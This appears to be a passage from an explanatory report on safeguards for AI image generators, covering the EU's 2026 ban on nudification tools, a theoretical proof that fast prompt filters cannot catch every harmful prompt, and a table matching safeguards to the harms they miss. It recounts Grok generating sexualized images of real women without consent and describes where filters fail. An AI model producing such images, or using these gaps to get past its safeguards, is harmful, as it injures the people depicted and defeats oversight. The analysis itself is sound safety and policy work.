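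The EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or that, without the person's explicit consent, generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or showing the person in "sexually explicit activities". The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It is part of a law amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The EU published the amending law on 24 July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

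The ban legally requires safeguards like those in image generators. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers may not put a system that can make this material on the EU market unless it has "adequate technical safeguards". Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, says these could include safe prompt design or abuse detection. A provider can't verify consent from a photo, so the easiest way to comply is probably to refuse to make any such pictures of real people.

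The wording may leave a gap. Many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, and regulators or courts will have to decide whether any of those count as showing intimate parts. American law could have a similar gap. The US "Take It Down" law could cover full nudity or explicit sex acts, but the Reuters journalists did not ask for either.

It is too early to judge the effect of the EU's ban on AI nudification. One day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are the best approach when regulators could enforce existing ones more vigorously.

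### A theoretical limit on filters

People who try to get round safeguards still sometimes succeed, and perhaps no filter can prevent this completely. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no prompt filter can distinguish all harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. A similar limit applies to output filters when it is hard to judge whether an answer would cause harm.

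The proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions and on specially constructed models, which the researchers accept are contrived. They rule out a guarantee that holds for every model, but do not measure how often the filters in Bing or ChatGPT fail. They also concern filters that work from outside the model. Anthropic's newer safeguard uses Claude's internal numbers in its first stage, so the result for prompt filters does not directly apply to it.

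### Which safeguards help with which causes

| Cause | Safeguard that helps most | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without a harmful request | Output checks | Harms that the output classifier has no category for |
| Harm spread over several turns | Checks of the whole conversation | Requests spread over separate chats or services |
| Harm outside the policy's categories | Quick policy updates | Everything that gets through before the update |
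| Facts that the content does not show | None of these directly | Pictures made without consent, false statements |
| A permissive rule | None | Everything that the rule allows |

Account restrictions are not in the table because they do not address any one cause. They limit how often the same person can do harm, but only after the provider has noticed the first violation, and only if the person needs an account. Someone who used Grok's website without an account, for example, had no account to restrict. X's limit to paying users had some of the same effect as account restrictions, because paying users are easier to identify.

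Harmful content can keep getting through while a company delays changing its policy. Microsoft blocked its list of terms two days after Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, but about three months after he first reported the problem internally. The New York Times estimate for Grok works out to about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, so even a one-day delay mattered.

When a filter has no information about whether the person in a picture consented, that person can provide it, but usually only after the picture has been made. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" on X about a sexualized picture of herself. A provider can remove the picture after a complaint like hers, but other people may already have saved copies.

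A filter enforces rules, so it can't correct a rule that is too permissive. Pressure to change the rule has to come from elsewhere, such as users, courts or regulators. X stopped its Grok account from putting real people in bikinis only after several governments had begun investigating, and even then it left the app and the website unchanged.
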